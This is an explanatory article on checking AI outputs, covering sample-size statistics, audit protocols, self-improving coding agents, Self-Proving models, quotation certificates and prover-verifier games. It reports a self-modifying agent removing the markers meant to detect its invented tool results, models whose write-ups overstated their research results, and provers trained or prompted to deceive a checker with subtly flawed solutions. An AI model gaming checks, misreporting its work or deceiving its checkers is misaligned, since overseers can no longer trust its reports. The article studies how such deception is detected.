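Counting the gates in a circuit gives the same answer every time. A model's accuracy is harder to compare because testers usually estimate it from a sample of questions, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. The typical size of this random error is called the standard error, and it equals √(p(1 − p)/n) for a model with true accuracy p tested on n independent questions.

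Suppose one system is right 80% of the time and its successor 82%, and each answers its own n questions. The standard error of the difference is

√((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18)/n) = √(0.3076/n).

A common standard requires the gap to be at least two standard errors. Here the gap is 0.02, so the standard error can be at most 0.01, which requires n = 0.3076/0.0001, or about 3,100 questions per system. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of n, so the number of questions needed grows as 1/g², where g is the gap. Telling 80% from 81% would take about 12,600 questions per system.

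Even with 3,100 questions per system, the measured gap varies enough that a true gap of two points would come out below two standard errors about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes about 6,200 questions per system.

Giving both systems the same questions can greatly reduce the number of questions needed, because those that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose only the new system is right on 4% of questions and only the old one on 2%. About 600 shared questions are then enough to make the two-point gap equal to two standard errors. The reduction depends on how often the systems disagree.

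### Letting an untrusted party do the testing

Some tests require an expert's time or a laboratory experiment, so even 600 may be too many for a buyer or regulator. The model's owner could run them, but has an interest in the result. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* shows how an auditor can leave most of the work to the owner anyway. Its simplest protocol has three steps:

1. The auditor chooses a random test set, whose size grows as 1/g².
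2. The owner runs the model on the whole set and reports whether each answer was right.
3. The auditor confirms that these verdicts add up to roughly the claimed score, then re-evaluates a random selection, whose size grows only as 1/g.

Suppose the model is right on 80% of 3,100 items but the owner reports 82%. At least 62 of the reported verdicts must then be false. Each random recheck has at least a 2% chance of finding one, so 149 rechecks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This works only if the owner reports every verdict before learning which ones the auditor will recheck.

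If the claimed score is within a set tolerance of the true score, the auditor accepts with probability at least 2/3. If the error exceeds that tolerance by more than g, the auditor rejects with probability at least 2/3, whatever the owner does. Between these limits is a grey zone of width g, where neither result is guaranteed. Repeating the check raises both probabilities. The paper also proves that any protocol needs on the order of 1/g evaluations by the auditor and 1/g² by the two parties together. To confirm an improvement, the auditor could check the scores of both systems, with grey zones narrow enough that the combined error stays below the claimed gap.

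The auditor must find test items as well as evaluate them. If the items come from a real population, such as a hospital's patients, the number of fresh cases the auditor has to collect still grows as 1/g², though the auditor needs to evaluate far fewer. If a public program generates the items, the auditor can avoid collecting cases. A lottery draw could select the test set after the owner has fixed the model, and any number of auditors could then reuse the owner's work. But the score would measure performance on generated items, which may differ from real ones.

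The method also assumes that the owner and auditor mostly agree about what counts as a right answer. If they agree on 99% of items but may disagree completely on the other 1%, the paper's protocol works only when g is above two percentage points, so it could not distinguish 80% from 82%.

A checker can test even less if two provers have opposing interests. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) considers a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact. Finding the true answer for one case may require making and purifying the proteins, then imaging them with an electron microscope. In the basic protocol, the researcher sends a sample of cases to both provers, who report what each model predicts and what the true answer is. If the provers agree on everything, the researcher uses their figures. If they differ, the researcher checks one disputed value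 and from then on believes whichever prover got it right. A single experiment is enough because the protocol assumes that one of the provers is always honest, so a prover caught in one false report must be the dishonest one.

If both provers are dishonest and tell the same lie, the researcher will never run the experiment that would expose it. Canetti and colleagues suggest the guarantees often seem to hold between two self-interested provers with opposing goals, but the formal definition requires at least one of them to be honest. Two companies promoting rival models might therefore work as provers, as long as neither gains from colluding.

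The basic protocol has trouble when both models are very accurate, since a random sample may contain no case on which they differ. In Canetti and colleagues' main protocol, the provers help find such cases, and the checker can confirm that they were selected at random. When every input is equally likely and an answer is simply right or wrong, the checker makes a single query to the ground truth and, with high probability, picks a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. The number of disagreements it must sample grows as 1/ε². The two systems above have error rates of 20% and 18%. With ε = 0.1, the checker can accept an error rate of at most 19.8%, so it has to choose the better system. For other distributions and ways of scoring errors, the guaranteed factor is 3 + ε, which would allow an error rate of 54%, so the checker could choose either system.

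This precision can require a great deal of computation from the provers. If they can only query the models, the number of queries they need may grow exponentially with the length of the input. Canetti and colleagues argued in March 2026 that even provers who can read the models' code must do exponential work, because the protocol could be used to solve problems such as 3-SAT. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October weakened that argument. However, a polynomial-time protocol would still give a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT, and nobody has found such a method.

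### Systems that improve themselves

A system that rewrites its own code has to check repeatedly whether its changes are improvements, and a mistake can affect later checks. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-rewriting system called a Gödel machine. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings and its goal. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that checks rewrites, but only after it has proved that making the change now serves the goal better than searching for another.

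If the axioms are true, the machine never accepts a change that lowers its expected score on its goal. It may reject many good changes because it can't prove that they are beneficial. The axioms are also a model of the world, and a proof can't show that they match it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial, and they replace the proof with tests.

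The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has it modify its own code, and runs the new version on programming tasks. It also keeps working versions that score lower than their parents, because a later change may build on them. Only the code around the language model changes, such as the tools for editing files. The best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

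If each version attempted 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference between 20% and 50% would be about 4.5 points, so chance could hardly explain the rise on SWE-bench. Smaller steps are less certain, especially when a system picks the best of many versions. Suppose twenty versions can all solve 20% of tasks, and each attempts a separate sample of 200. The best of them will score about 25% on average, through luck alone. Testing the winner again on fresh tasks would remove this advantage. Fresh tasks do not help if a version interferes with the test itself. In one case, a version removed the markers that the experimenters used to detect invented tool results. (Training can also reward this kind of gaming.)

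Developers also have to decide whether to believe an AI system's own account of its gains. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but the models' write-ups overstated these results.

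Epoch could tell how much GPT-5.6 Sol's method helped because it had a baseline and the human method's known gain to compare with. The model's method achieved 15% of that gain. A reader with only the write-up would have had to rerun the experiments to find that out. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

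## Answers that carry evidence for a fixed checker

If an AI system provides only its own account of its work, a person may have to redo the work to check it. The system can avoid this by providing evidence with each answer. A certifying algorithm is designed to do so, but a neural network has to learn how. Amit and colleagues train Self-Proving models, which answer a question and then try to prove to a checker that the answer is right. A person writes the checker for one task and proves that it is sound, and the checker stays fixed while the model is trained.

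### Proving a greatest common divisor

Their test task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 1071 and 462, Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last non-zero remainder, 21, is the answer. The same steps provide the certificate. From the second line, 21 = 462 − 3 × 147, and from the first, 147 = 1071 − 2 × 462. Putting these together gives

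21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071.

The prover sends the answer 21 with the coefficients 7 and −3. The checker confirms that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 3234 − 3213 = 21. It then divides 1071 and 462 by 21 and gets 51 and 22 with no remainder. The divisions show that 21 is a common divisor, and the equation rules out a larger one, as in the earlier example with 21 and 15.

A wrong answer always fails one of these tests. Suppose the prover claims that the answer is 7. This divides both numbers, but any sum of multiples of 1071 and 462 is a multiple of 21, so no coefficients give 7. If the prover claims 42, it can offer the true equation 42 = 14 × 462 − 6 × 1071, but 42 doesn't divide 1071. The checker uses no randomness, and its soundness error is zero.

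The check takes two multiplications, a subtraction and two divisions for any pair of numbers. Euclid's algorithm needed three divisions for this pair, so checking saves no work here, but the algorithm needs 18 divisions for 6765 and 4181.

### A guarantee for the checker and an average for the model

The checker V has to be sound in the strict sense given earlier, on every input and against every prover, with soundness error s. The model only has to succeed on average. Let μ be the distribution that the questions come from, and P a model with weights θ. Amit and colleagues define the model's Verifiability as

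ver(θ) = Pr[V accepts (x, y) after interacting with P],

where x is a random question from μ and y is the model's answer to it. The model is β-Self-Proving if ver(θ) is at least β. The title under which Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) published the work, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, refers to this asymmetry.

The two standards differ because no training method can guarantee that a model will behave perfectly on every input. A model trained on numbers below 10,000 may do badly on larger ones. Its Verifiability would then fall and users would see more rejections, but the checker would still reject every wrong divisor.

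High Verifiability also implies high accuracy. The checker accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, so a β-Self-Proving model must answer correctly at least β − s of the time. If β is 96% and s is 1%, the model answers at least 95% of questions correctly. High accuracy does not imply high Verifiability, since a model can give a correct answer without being able to prove it.

All the methods in this section depend on already having a sound checker. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) instead fixes the model that produces the answers and learns the checker. *Neural Interactive Proofs* also trains checkers, for tasks where writing a formal specification is impractical, such as judging code against a description in ordinary language.

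### Two ways to train the prover

Amit and colleagues call their first method Transcript Learning. A transcript is the answer followed by every message between prover and checker, which for the pair above is 21, 7 and −3. The developer collects transcripts that the checker accepts and trains the model to reproduce them.

A model writes in small units called tokens. If it gives the successive tokens of an accepted transcript probabilities α₁, α₂ and so on, its chance of reproducing the whole transcript is their product. Each training step changes the weights in the direction

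(α₁ × α₂ × …) × (∇log α₁ + ∇log α₂ + …),

where ∇ marks the direction of steepest increase. Averaged over questions and transcripts, this is the direction that most increases the model's chance of matching an accepted transcript. That chance can never exceed the model's Verifiability, because the checker accepts any exact match. Training therefore raises a lower bound on the quantity the developer wants.

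The bound can be loose because an answer may have many valid proofs. For example, 21 also equals 19 × 1071 − 44 × 462. A model that sent 19 and −44 would convince the checker, but Transcript Learning would count this as a failure to match.

The other method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, gives credit for any proof that works:

1. The model receives a random question and writes an answer and a proof.
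2. The developer runs the checker on them.
3. If the checker accepts, training makes every token of that output more likely. If it rejects, the weights stay the same.

On average these steps follow the direction that increases Verifiability itself, and they need no example proofs. Amit and colleagues regard the verifiable rewards that developers now use on large language models as an implementation of this method. A program can check far more attempts than a person could, but it gives only a yes or no at the end of each attempt. A model whose proofs never pass learns nothing. If one proof in a million passed, only about one in every 490 batches of 2,048 attempts would contain a success. Amit and colleagues therefore train the model by imitation first, then use reinforcement to improve it.

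Imitation needs a supply of accepted transcripts, and one source is an honest prover that runs in a reasonable time. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes doubly-efficient interactive proofs, in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the checker's running time grows almost in proportion to the input's size. Such proofs exist for large classes of problems. But where a developer can already run an honest prover, as with greatest common divisors, the model is learning to do something an ordinary program does.

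The other source is more useful for hard problems. The developer makes the certificate first and then builds a question to fit it. For example, some cryptographic systems need a prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is hard when p is large, but the developer can choose the factors first, multiply them, and check whether adding 1 gives a prime. Multiplying 2, 3 and 5 gives 30, and 31 is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns specific to the process that generated them and then fail on questions from other sources.

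Transcript Learning provably reaches a Verifiability of 1 − ε, given enough samples, if the chance of matching a transcript is a concave function of the weights. Roughly, this means the function has a single peak that training can climb without getting stuck. Neural networks do not generally satisfy this assumption. The number of samples required grows with the square of the proof's length, so halving the length cuts the number to a quarter. The reinforcement method has no corresponding theorem.

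### What the experiments found

Amit and colleagues trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They then tested it on 1,000 pairs it had not seen, measuring how often it gave the right divisor and how often it also gave coefficients that passed the check.

| Training | Right answer | Right answer with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | No proofs |
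| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with working shown | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the checker rejected 39.7% of the model's outputs, although only 1.2% of its answers were wrong. About 97% of the rejected answers were therefore correct. The user could rely on every accepted answer but would learn almost nothing from a rejection.

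Reinforcement helped, but slowly. It took four million training steps, which ran for more than a month on one graphics processor. (The paper gives the starting model's Verifiability as 40% in one place and 48% in another.)

Showing the working was much more effective. In this version, the training transcripts include the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm before the coefficients. When the model answers, it writes out its own steps, and a simple program removes them before the proof goes to the checker. Each run took about 75 minutes. Accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than for the model that gave only answers, a small loss given that this model proved 96% of its answers.

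At every cutoff Amit and colleagues tried, the model proved more answers than it could have by only carrying out the steps it was shown, so it had learned something beyond copying the procedure. A model that had only learned to copy five steps of working, for example, could not prove an answer that takes Euclid's algorithm six.

The choice of base also helped. Amit and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, so the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. In base 10, it shows this only for 2 and 5. The last digits of 1071 and 462 in base 210 are 21 and 42, which makes their greatest common divisor, 21, easy to guess. Across 68 other bases, those with more prime factors gave higher Verifiability, though only by a few percentage points.

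These results show that a network can learn to write certificates for one arithmetic task that has a very good checker. Each new task would need its own checker and, with these methods, its own trained model. Amit and colleagues suggest training one general model for many checkers but have not done so. The definition already covers more ambitious systems, including models that write proofs for the proof assistant Lean.

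### Quotations as certificates

A program can confirm that a trial report contains the sentence "The drug did not reduce deaths in patients over 65," although it cannot compute whether the drug saves lives. The certificate for the claim that the report contains this sentence is the exact quotation and its location in the document. The checker compares the characters with those in its own copy of the document, so an invented quotation fails however plausible it sounds. The checker can safely ignore differences in line breaks and the shape of quotation marks, but not missing words, because leaving out "not" would reverse the meaning of the sentence.

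Even an exact match can mislead, because the words "reduce deaths in patients over 65" also appear in that sentence. Requiring whole sentences would prevent this, but the report might withdraw the finding in the next sentence, or it might be quoting a view it later rejects.

*Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* proposes building AI reports around this kind of check. The AI system would look for a primary source and answer with an exact quotation, long enough for the reader to judge its meaning, and its author's name. One click would open the full document with the passage highlighted. If the source was quoting someone else, the report would name both people. A simple program or a small, fast model would check that the quotation matches the source. For important questions, a more capable model would look for evidence on both sides, also in exact quotations.

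The proposal also includes its author's instructions to Claude to search for the text rather than rely on memory, and to admit when it cannot find a reliable source. A commenter found a practical obstacle in Claude's standard instructions on its website, which allowed only one direct quotation per source, of fewer than 15 words, apparently because of copyright.

Another commenter objects that the method works only when somebody has stated the fact clearly, and cannot cover explanation, synthesis or original reasoning. The author agrees and accepts that these make up most of what people want from language models. The suggested remedy is to label inferences separately and have the system check its synthesis against the sources afterwards. Readers could then see which statements are quotations, but no program could guarantee that the inferences follow from them.

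Checking a long report also requires dividing it into claims, which can introduce errors. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, warn that inaccurate or incomplete claims compromise fact-checking. For example, if a report states that a drug halved deaths among patients under 50, but the extracted claim is "the drug halved deaths", the checker may reject a true statement because the age limit is missing.

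A quotation proves that the source contains the words, but not that they are true. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about any check against a retrieved document. Forethought's *Design Sketches* proposes tools to help people judge what to trust. Readers could look up where a claim came from, how robust it is, and the author's track record on the topic. This would help them decide how much to believe a source, but a good track record doesn't prove that a new claim is true.

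Cunningham expects a looser kind of certificate to spread, in which a document comes with a checklist showing whether Claude, Gemini and GPT each found its facts accurate, its logic consistent, its central idea novel and its writing readable. The checklist covers properties that no matching program can test, but none of the ticks has a soundness guarantee. Three ticks may also provide little more evidence than one if the models share flaws.

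### A checker who makes mistakes

A person often has to decide whether a passage supports a claim, and may get it wrong. Zhang and colleagues adapt interactive proofs to this situation. A language model makes a claim and a person questions it. The claim must be definitely true or false and cannot change during the review. The person can ask only a limited number of questions before getting tired. The language model may have unlimited computing power and may adapt its replies to everything that has happened so far.

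For each check, the theory needs three numbers from outside:

- q, the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim.
- c, the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly.
- a, the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate reply when the claim is true.

Sometimes q can be derived mathematically. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two square tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the checker picks a random column t of zeros and ones, multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C × t. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model reports 51 in place of 50. With t = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the checker misses the error. With t = (1, 1), A × (B × t) is (41, 93) but C × t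 is (41, 94), so the checker catches it. Any wrong product fails this check at least half the time, so q is 1/2.

A false claim is sure to fail only when the person performs the check correctly and the check catches the error. It therefore passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by q̄, and any failed check ends the review with a rejection. To limit the probability of false acceptance to δ, the person accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the tables have 20 rows and 20 columns, the person is right about 99% of the time on each check, and δ is 5%, so the score must reach 20. The score is about 15 after four passed checks and 31 after five, so the person accepts after the fifth.

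This rule works because, if the claim is false, the expected score after the next check is no higher than the present score. A gambler who starts with £1 and bets only at fair or unfavourable odds has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching £20, however they choose their bets. Likewise, even a dishonest model has at most a 5% chance of getting a false claim accepted, whatever it replies and whenever the review stops.

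Accepting a true claim does require some honesty from the system, because every reply must be adequate and the person must perform every check correctly. If a is the probability that a reply is adequate and c is the probability that the person performs a check correctly, the guaranteed probability of acceptance is a × c multiplied across all the checks. If a and c are both 99%, a true product will pass all five checks at least 90% of the time.

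In this example, several small checks do better than one complete one. Multiplying the tables directly would catch every error if the person made no mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues assume this would happen only 93.8% of the time. The limit on false acceptance would then be 6.2%, above the 5% target, while five small checks lower it to 3.3%. The comparison depends on assumed figures for mental effort. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed effort of the full multiplication, it also meets the target.

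Random checks of a long schedule remain inefficient under this rule. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with 100 requirements, a person who performs each check correctly 90% of the time needs 332 passes to reach the 5% target, even if every question tests a random requirement. If four in five questions instead follow up on something in the conversation, the number rises to 1,663, because nobody knows in advance how likely those questions are to expose a fault.

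The limit also applies to only one review of one claim. If the model may revise its answer and start a new review, each review is another chance for a false claim to be accepted. If each review has a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, ten independent reviews of false claims would accept at least one about 40% of the time.

### When the checker repeats a mistake

Suppose one reviewer in ten misunderstands how to compare times in a schedule and passes every conflict, while the other nine make no mistakes. Suppose also that each check would expose the false claim if done correctly. If one reviewer, picked at random, does all the checks, the chance of accepting the false claim is 10% however many checks there are, because a confused reviewer passes every one. Two checks would reduce it to 1% only if the mistakes were independent.

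Zhang and colleagues allow mistakes to depend on each other, but they require c to hold after every possible history, including one in which the person has already made an unnoticed error. After the confused reviewer's first mistake, the chance of a correct second check is zero, so later passes cannot add to the score. A different reviewer could help, and so could a different kind of check that the same misunderstanding does not affect.

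Repeated questions still help when mistakes are only partly linked. Suppose the reviewer performs the next check correctly at least 60% of the time, even after an error. With q at 1/2, q̄ is 0.7, and nine passes are enough to meet the 5% target. But in the worst case, the chance of accepting a true claim falls to 0.6⁹, or about 1%. The actual chance may be much higher, but relying on a higher figure would require better evidence about the reviewer.

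The prover can also cause the person's mistakes, because an accurate reply may be arranged in a way that makes it harder to check. The value of c has to allow for this, and an average success rate across many people does not establish c. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which an adviser argued for an answer and a human judge asked questions. Many of the judges' errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In other experiments they cite, each person judged a single step of an argument. The judgements varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

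Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out Zhang and colleagues' checks reliably enough. They propose an experiment that would give people the same claims and the same total time in three conditions: one complete check, small checks with all the evidence laid out, and small checks with evidence on request. Comparing the last two would show whether questioning the model helps. It may not always help, since a person can run the multiplication check on a finished answer without questioning the model.

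Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which a second language model replaces the person. The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The table shows how often the checking model accepted the prover's first answer without the prover changing it.

| Prover and checker | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
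| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the easier questions, both checkers strongly favoured right answers. On the harder ones, Haiku accepted 158 answers and only 24 were right, so its approval was no reason to trust an answer. In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet had to defend an answer it knew to be wrong. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, and 9% when Sonnet also knew that the checker was a smaller model, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

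These checkers chose their own questions and kept no score, so the theorems do not apply to them. *Trust but Verify*, where most of the runs come from, claims no formal soundness or completeness. Its experiments use the models as released, with no training in how to give or judge a proof.

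## Training against a learned checker, and what it costs in accuracy

Sonnet rarely convinced Haiku that a wrong answer was right when instructed to deceive it, but the experimenters had not trained Sonnet to deceive. Zhang and colleagues caution that their figures cover two styles of deception, not every prover that adapts to its checker. A prover-verifier game trains both the prover and the checker, but the learned checker has no proof of soundness, unlike the hand-written checkers used with Self-Proving models.

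### Why the checker has to commit first

Anil and colleagues built the game around yes-or-no questions. The checker is a neural network that gives each answer a probability. Its loss is −log p(right answer), which is zero when the checker is certain and right. The prover's loss is −log p(yes), whatever the right answer is. The two therefore cooperate when the right answer is yes and oppose each other when it is no.

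In one of their tasks, a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares contains a plus sign, three squares across, in one of the two colours. The checker must name the colour but can look at only part of the grid, and the prover sends it a position to inspect. Suppose the prover always argues for blue. If the plus is blue, the prover does best to send its position. If the plus is red, the prover can only point to the patch that looks most like a blue plus, and a checker that inspects the patch will reject the claim. The networks learned this procedure by playing the game.

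Whether the prover and checker learn anything useful depends on which settles on a strategy first. Suppose the prover goes first and half of the right answers are "yes". If its messages reveal the truth, the checker will learn to give "yes" a probability of, say, 99% when the right answer is "yes" and 1% when it is "no". The prover's average loss is then about 2.3. If its messages reveal nothing, the checker can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 50% every time, and the prover's loss is 0.69. The prover therefore does best by sending uninformative messages, a strategy Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone", after a disinformation tactic.

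When the checker commits first to a rule such as "say yes only if there is a blue plus at the position given", the prover's best reply is to send true positions whenever it can. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader picks its strategy knowing that a follower will respond as well as possible. The checker must also commit before it sees the question. Otherwise it could adopt the rule "always say yes" for a question whose answer is yes, and never learn to use the prover's messages.

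Anil and colleagues prove that if a perfect protocol exists and the checker commits first in this way, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If both players choose at once, there are also useless equilibria. For example, the checker may ignore every message while the prover sends noise, and neither gains by changing alone. In their experiments, they still look for equilibria of the simultaneous game, because working out how the prover would respond to each change in the checker takes a lot of computation.

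They therefore had to test what the training produced. A checker can score well during training by spotting a "tell", some quirk of the prover's messages that gives away its false claims, and a better prover would drop the quirk. So they froze the checker and either kept training the prover or adjusted the messages directly to win acceptance. On the grid task, the checker from the game still rejected at least 99% of false claims. A checker trained with a prover that always cooperated rejected none. (The paper's table labels these figures "precision", but a checker that accepts every true claim cannot have zero precision. The caption has "specificity", the share of false claims rejected, which fits.)

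### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the game to grade-school math problems, using language models from the GPT-4 family. The prover writes a solution that ends in an answer, and the checker scores it. The same prover model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the checker, and in the sneaky role, convincing solutions with wrong answers. The researchers prompt the sneaky prover to include a subtle flaw, on the pretext that this will help a student.

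A program compares the final answer with an answer key, so training needs no human ratings of clarity. The program also counts flawed working as correct if it ends in the right number.

The checker learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. If V is the score it gives, its loss on a pair is

−log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The loss is 0.13 when the right solution scores two points higher and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a small penalty on V² keeps the scores themselves from drifting.

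The prover writes a batch of solutions for one problem in one role, and the training program subtracts the batch's average score from each. The reward is then:

- the remaining score, if it is above zero and the answer suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky);
- minus the remaining score, if it is above zero and the answer does not suit the role;
- −1, if the remaining score is zero or less.

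Suppose the checker gives a helpful prover's four solutions scores of 5, 3, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average of 2 leaves 3, 1, −2 and −2. The top solution earns 3 if its answer is right and −3 if it is wrong. The bottom two each earn −1 even if they are right, so the prover gains nothing from a correct solution that the checker scores below average. Oddly, a wrong solution that scores half a point above average earns the helpful prover −0.5, a smaller penalty than the −1 for a correct solution that scores below average.

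Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect the helpful and sneaky roles developed different styles, so the checker could judge solutions by style and ignore the mathematics. A very small model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones throughout training with this reward. With the main reward, it could do so almost perfectly at the end of the first round but did no better than chance in the last round.

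Each round has the same order:

1. The checker starts again from its original weights. It trains on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. The prover also starts again from its original weights, and trains in both roles against the new checker.
3. The new prover's solutions join the pool for the next round.

The checker and the prover train on separate halves of the problems. Any trick that fools one checker becomes training material for the next, so the sneaky prover has to find a new one. In one problem from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover gets Shawna's age right but then writes that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3,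 it calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to see that Shawna's age should be 3 × 3.

### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues prove a theorem similar to that of Anil and colleagues. If the checker leads and the game is at equilibrium, the helpful prover always writes correct solutions that fully convince the checker, and the checker rejects every wrong one. The converse also holds. The theorem assumes that the prover can implement any function from problems to solutions, which no actual language model can do.

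The proof also assumes that the leading checker reaches zero loss, which a limited checker may not do. If every available checker gave all solutions the same score, the best one would rate each solution 50% likely to be correct. With the helpful prover writing correct solutions and the sneaky prover writing incorrect ones, none of the three could gain by changing, so this would be an equilibrium even though the checker couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A small language model is a much better checker than that, but the theorem doesn't establish that it is good enough. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge that training neural networks isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

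### Forty-five seconds per solution

For comparison, a prover trained only to get the final answer right became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked each question several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

They then asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were valid, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The main study collected 15,983 judgements, balanced between right and wrong solutions, and left out four contractors who did no better than chance. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the solutions optimised for correctness as on less optimised ones. The effect was largest on questions the model often got wrong, where readers most need to check the solution.

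With each round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged them as well as they judged the original model's solutions, although the prover was by then much more accurate than that model. This is good evidence that training against a small model can help human readers, at least when they are in a hurry. The study didn't test whether people with ten minutes and a pencil would have had trouble with the unintelligible solutions. Its wrong solutions were also the helpful prover's own mistakes rather than deliberate attempts to mislead.

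The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. In an earlier pilot, ten contractors who had a minute per solution judged the sneaky ones less accurately in later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice should have made the contractors better, so it cannot explain the decline, but fatigue could.

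If the decline is real, the game also produces a model that is good at misleading people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using that model to train AI critics. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day warn that training systems to be as persuasive as possible could lead to the manipulation of humans.

### How large the checker should be

In the main experiments, the checker's initial training (pretraining) used about 1/1,000 as much computation as the prover's. Training against the checker went much the same way at ratios up to about 1/60 but became unstable at 1/10,000. One prover trained at 1/10,000 answered the question about Shawna's father with a string of phrases about "useful notations" and concluded that he "paid a total of 385 dollars".

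Training failed differently when the checker was as large as the prover. The prover solved problems well but explained its solutions poorly, and the checker did not become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker similar to itself. They could not rule out that badly tuned settings caused the failures at either extreme of checker size. Nobody knows where a human reader would fall on this scale, or whether the range of useful checker sizes stays the same as provers improve.

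To test whether the checkers had learned more than the patterns of the prover they trained against, Kirchner and colleagues used three different rewards to train new sneaky provers that shared no weights with a helpful one. Later checkers generally took more training steps to fool. Within 8,000 steps, none of the attacks beat a checker of relative size 1/100 from after the initial round, but two of the three could still beat one of relative size 1/1,000 until round 4.

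These figures show that the checker became harder to fool. They do not establish soundness as defined, because an attacker might train for longer or use the checker's own weights to search for an argument it accepts. Kirchner and colleagues say their set of attacks is far from complete.

Another variant dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the checker. Checkers trained this way became harder to fool in some respects, but the pilot study found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions.

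### The legibility tax

The game's helpful prover solved about 60% of test problems, while the prover trained only for correctness solved about 80%. This 20-point difference is the legibility tax. OpenAI describes this as keeping half of the accuracy gain from training only for correctness, which would put the original model at about 40%.

Kirchner and colleagues think this comparison may overstate the loss in accuracy, because the model had to use the same text to work out its answer and to explain it. People seldom solve a problem by writing only sentences fit for a reader. The comparison also depends on when training stops, because the prover trained for correctness was more legible earlier in training, when it was less accurate. They knew of no principled way to choose a stopping point.

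Newer models show a related but weaker pattern. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models. They gave much smaller models increasing portions of each piece and measured how often those models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the smaller models less, with a correlation of −0.39. Differences in length explained little of this correlation.

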